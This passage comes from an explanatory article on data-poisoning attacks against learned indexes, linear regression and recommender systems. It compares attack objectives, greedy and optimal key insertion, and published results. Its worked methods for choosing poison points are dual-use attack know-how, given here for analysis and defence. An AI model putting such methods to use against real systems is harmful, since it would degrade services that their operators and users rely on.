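| Synthetic, evenly spread | Two-stage index | 150× | 1,000× |
| Synthetic, log-normal distribution | Two-stage index | 300× | 3,000× |
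| Salaries of county employees in Miami | Two-stage index | 24× | 70× |

The paper's abstract gives 3,000× for the whole two-stage index as well, but the experiments support only 300×. On a second real dataset, the latitudes of about 303,000 schools, the index's error rose by a factor of between 4 and 24, as it did for the salaries.

These ratios depend heavily on how well the model fitted before the attack. A line fits evenly spread keys very closely, so even a modest error afterwards is a large multiple of the original error. It fits normally distributed keys poorly even before the attack, so the ratio has less room to grow. The attacks also did less damage when the original keys already filled most of the available numbers.

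A hundredfold rise in squared error corresponds to roughly a tenfold rise in distance, and the researchers found that a poisoned line could force the system to read up to 10 times as many memory locations. On the salary data, adding 10% more keys tripled the average distance between predicted and true positions. The researchers did not measure search times, because the optimised code behind the original learned index was not public.

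### The worst possible attack on a line

The greedy attack saves time by trying only the unused numbers next to existing keys. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had no proof that this always finds the best choice, but Sato and colleagues proved it for a single inserted key. As the key moves across a gap between two stored keys, the error may rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, so it is always highest at one end of the gap.

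With several keys, the greedy attack can miss the best combination. In the seven-key example, it inserts 12 and then 10, but 37 and 38 do more harm:

| Keys inserted | Error over all stored keys | Error over the seven original keys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 12 | 0.298 | 0.341 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.560 | 0.505 |
| 37 and 38 | 0.602 | 0.713 |

Neither 37 nor 38 is the best single choice, so a greedy attack, which never reconsiders its first key, can't find this pair. Sato and colleagues prove that in an optimal attack, every inserted key is next to an original key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other inserted keys. This narrows the search enough to find the exact optimum for small problems. With 50 original keys and up to five inserted ones, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93% of the highest possible error.

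For larger problems they calculate an upper limit. To do this, they strengthen the attacker by letting it repeat keys and, as in the guarantees for classifiers, choose its attack after seeing the slope of the line. For any fixed slope, the worst attack either places all its keys at one existing key or splits them between the smallest and largest, so there are few cases to check.

In 3,000 tests with 1,000 original keys, the limit was at most 1.25 times the greedy attack's error, and 1.03 times on average. The gap was sometimes wider with other numbers of keys, and in the worst case the greedy attack reached 64% of the limit.

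This limit applies to the error on the stored keys themselves, so unlike those guarantees, it doesn't need the training data to resemble future data. A defender who knows the original keys could use the limit to work out how many insertions an index can tolerate before its squared error might rise tenfold. In some of the tests, inserting 4% was enough to cause a tenfold rise.

### From prediction error to search time

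Search time rises much less than squared error. Sato and colleagues found that lookups of the original keys took up to 1.6 times as long when the attacker inserted new keys equal to 20% of the original number. Inserting randomly chosen keys had almost no effect. Their search moves away from the predicted position in steps that double in size until it passes the target, then narrows the range. A tenfold increase in distance therefore adds only three or four doublings and a similar number of narrowing steps.

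In a more elaborate index, a higher training error may not slow searches. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, tested ALEX, an index that leaves gaps for new keys and reorganises itself as they arrive. The attack chose keys to raise the mean squared error before the index was ready for use. Even when the number of inserted keys was 20% of the number of original keys, lookups of the original keys took at most 3% longer, and the small variations looked like noise. This may be partly because ALEX divides its keys among many linear models, so an attack on a model of the whole set need not hurt the local models much.

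Inserting keys in batches while the ALEX index was running slowed lookups by up to 2.8 times. The insertions forced the index to expand and split its storage. Keys picked at random did about as much damage by the end as keys picked using the index's internal structure, and neither set was chosen to raise the training error.

Another design, the PGM-index, keeps its prediction error within a fixed limit by using more memory when necessary. It covers the sorted keys with as few line segments as that limit allows. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) therefore has the attacker maximise the number of segments. Inserting poison keys equal to 10% of the original number increased the number of segments, and the size of the index, by up to 120 times. In every test, the attack achieved at least 52% of the maximum possible number of segments. The attacker was again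 maximising what the defender's algorithm minimises, but here that was the number of segments, so mean squared error would have been the wrong score.

### The same score on ordinary regression

Wen, Zhao and colleagues applied a contaminated-training score to ordinary linear regression in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. Their attack, Nopt, maximises

E = | L(clean and poisoned points) / L(clean points) − (n + p)/n |

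where L is a sum of squared errors plus any regularisation term. Without that term, E is zero if the model fits the poisoned points as well as the clean ones. If L(clean points) is the clean model's loss, the attacker can't change it. Raising E above zero then means raising the loss on the contaminated training set.

Wen and colleagues compared Nopt with Opt, their name for the attack by Jagielski and colleagues that leaves the poisoned points out of the score. They tested both on four datasets (house prices, loans, warfarin doses and bicycle hire) with four types of linear regression. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Nopt produced the larger mean squared error in all 16 cases. They summarise the advantage as a factor of 1.2 to 4.0, depending on the dataset, though the individual results range from about 1.1 to 4.2.

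These figures probably don't measure error on new data. The researchers divided each dataset into equal training, validation and test sets, but they don't say that any of the reported errors are test errors. When they explain why Nopt does better, they refer to the final model's error "on the training data set". They don't say whether that set includes the poisoned points, although their stated aim is to make the whole set more dispersed.

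Their results for defences also suggest that they measured error on training data. On the bicycle data, the mean squared error is 0.015 for the clean model and about 10⁻¹⁹ after their defence removes suspicious points. A model could fit a selected subset of its training points that closely, but it is very unlikely to fit an ordinary test set so well.

If the reported error includes the poisoned points, it has the weakness shown in the previous section, where a mixture of 0s and 1s scored higher than a more harmful attack. An attack can also raise this error without changing the model. Suppose the defender in the four-response example has 20 copies of each response, 80 in all, and the attacker adds 20 more.

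| Responses added | Fitted w | Error on the contaminated training set | Error on the clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| Twenty 1s | 0.56 | 0.0744 | 0.0446 |
| Nine 1s and eleven 0s | 0.45 | 0.0755 | 0.0325 |

The mixture doesn't change any future prediction, but it more than doubles the error on the contaminated training set. The whole increase comes from the attacker's own points, which the model fails to fit. In the seven-key index, the inserted key had almost no error, and any error it did have would have lengthened the search for a user who looked it up.

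Nopt may still be a stronger attack. If the reported figures cover only the clean training points, they are better evidence of this, since Opt was designed to raise the error on those points and Nopt raised it further. But one table lists the same errors for three types of regression at a poisoning rate of 20% that another lists for LASSO alone at 4%, 12% and 20%, so at least one table must be wrong. Opt may also have been a weak baseline. For LASSO on house prices at 20%, Jagielski and colleagues reported a test error of 0.369 for their best attack, while the figures here are 0.085 for Opt and 0.10 for Nopt. Measuring both attacks on the test set would show which does more harm.

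### Recommender systems

A recommender system falls between an index and ordinary regression. It learns from the ratings users have already given and is used to predict the missing ones. Both sets of ratings involve the same users and films, so the defender knows in advance which predictions the system might have to make. An error on a film that a user has already rated matters little, because the system has the actual rating.

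Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, studied attackers who create fake users with carefully chosen ratings. The systems they attacked fill in a table of users and items by assuming that a small number of underlying patterns explain the ratings. For an availability attack, the score is

R = Σ (rating predicted after the attack − rating predicted before it)²

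The sum covers only the missing ratings of genuine users. It leaves out the ratings used to train the system and the fake users' ratings.

Like W_tr in unregularised linear regression, this score is higher when predictions change more, and it needs no held-out data. But Li and colleagues apply it to the predictions that users will receive, not to predictions on the training data.

But a changed prediction can be more accurate than the original. If someone would give a film 5 stars and the attack moves the system's prediction from 3 to 4, the prediction has improved, but R still rises by 1. The same problem affects their experiments on the MovieLens film ratings, where they report a root mean square error but calculate it between the poisoned and clean systems' predictions. Their optimised fake users changed the predictions more than random ones did, but this doesn't show how much less accurate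 the predictions became.

The attacker could estimate accuracy by hiding some known ratings and using them as a validation set. This would be closer to W_val, but the hidden ratings may not be a fair sample of the missing ones, since people tend to choose films they expect to like.

### Which inputs count?

To choose a score, list the inputs on which people will judge the deployed system, then find the objective that averages over them.

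| System | Inputs that count | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| House-price model | Houses not yet sold | Validation error |
| Learned index, all records in use | Every stored key, including inserted ones | Error on the contaminated training set |
| Learned index, inserted records never requested | The original keys at their new positions | Error on the original keys |
| Recommender | Missing ratings of genuine users | Error on held-out ratings, or the change in predictions if none are available |

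The list depends on how people use the system as well as on its type. Sato and colleagues note in their work on the PGM-index that an index may also have to find the largest stored key that does not exceed a given number, which may not itself be in the index. For such queries, a sample of likely requests would be a better guide than the stored keys alone.

Some inputs may also matter more than others. In the seven-key example, inserting 37 and 38 does the most damage if users request every key equally often. But if nearly all requests are for key 13, inserting 10 and 12 is worse, because the prediction for that key is off by 1.27 positions instead of 0.27. An attacker or tester who knows how often users request each key should weight each key's error by that frequency.
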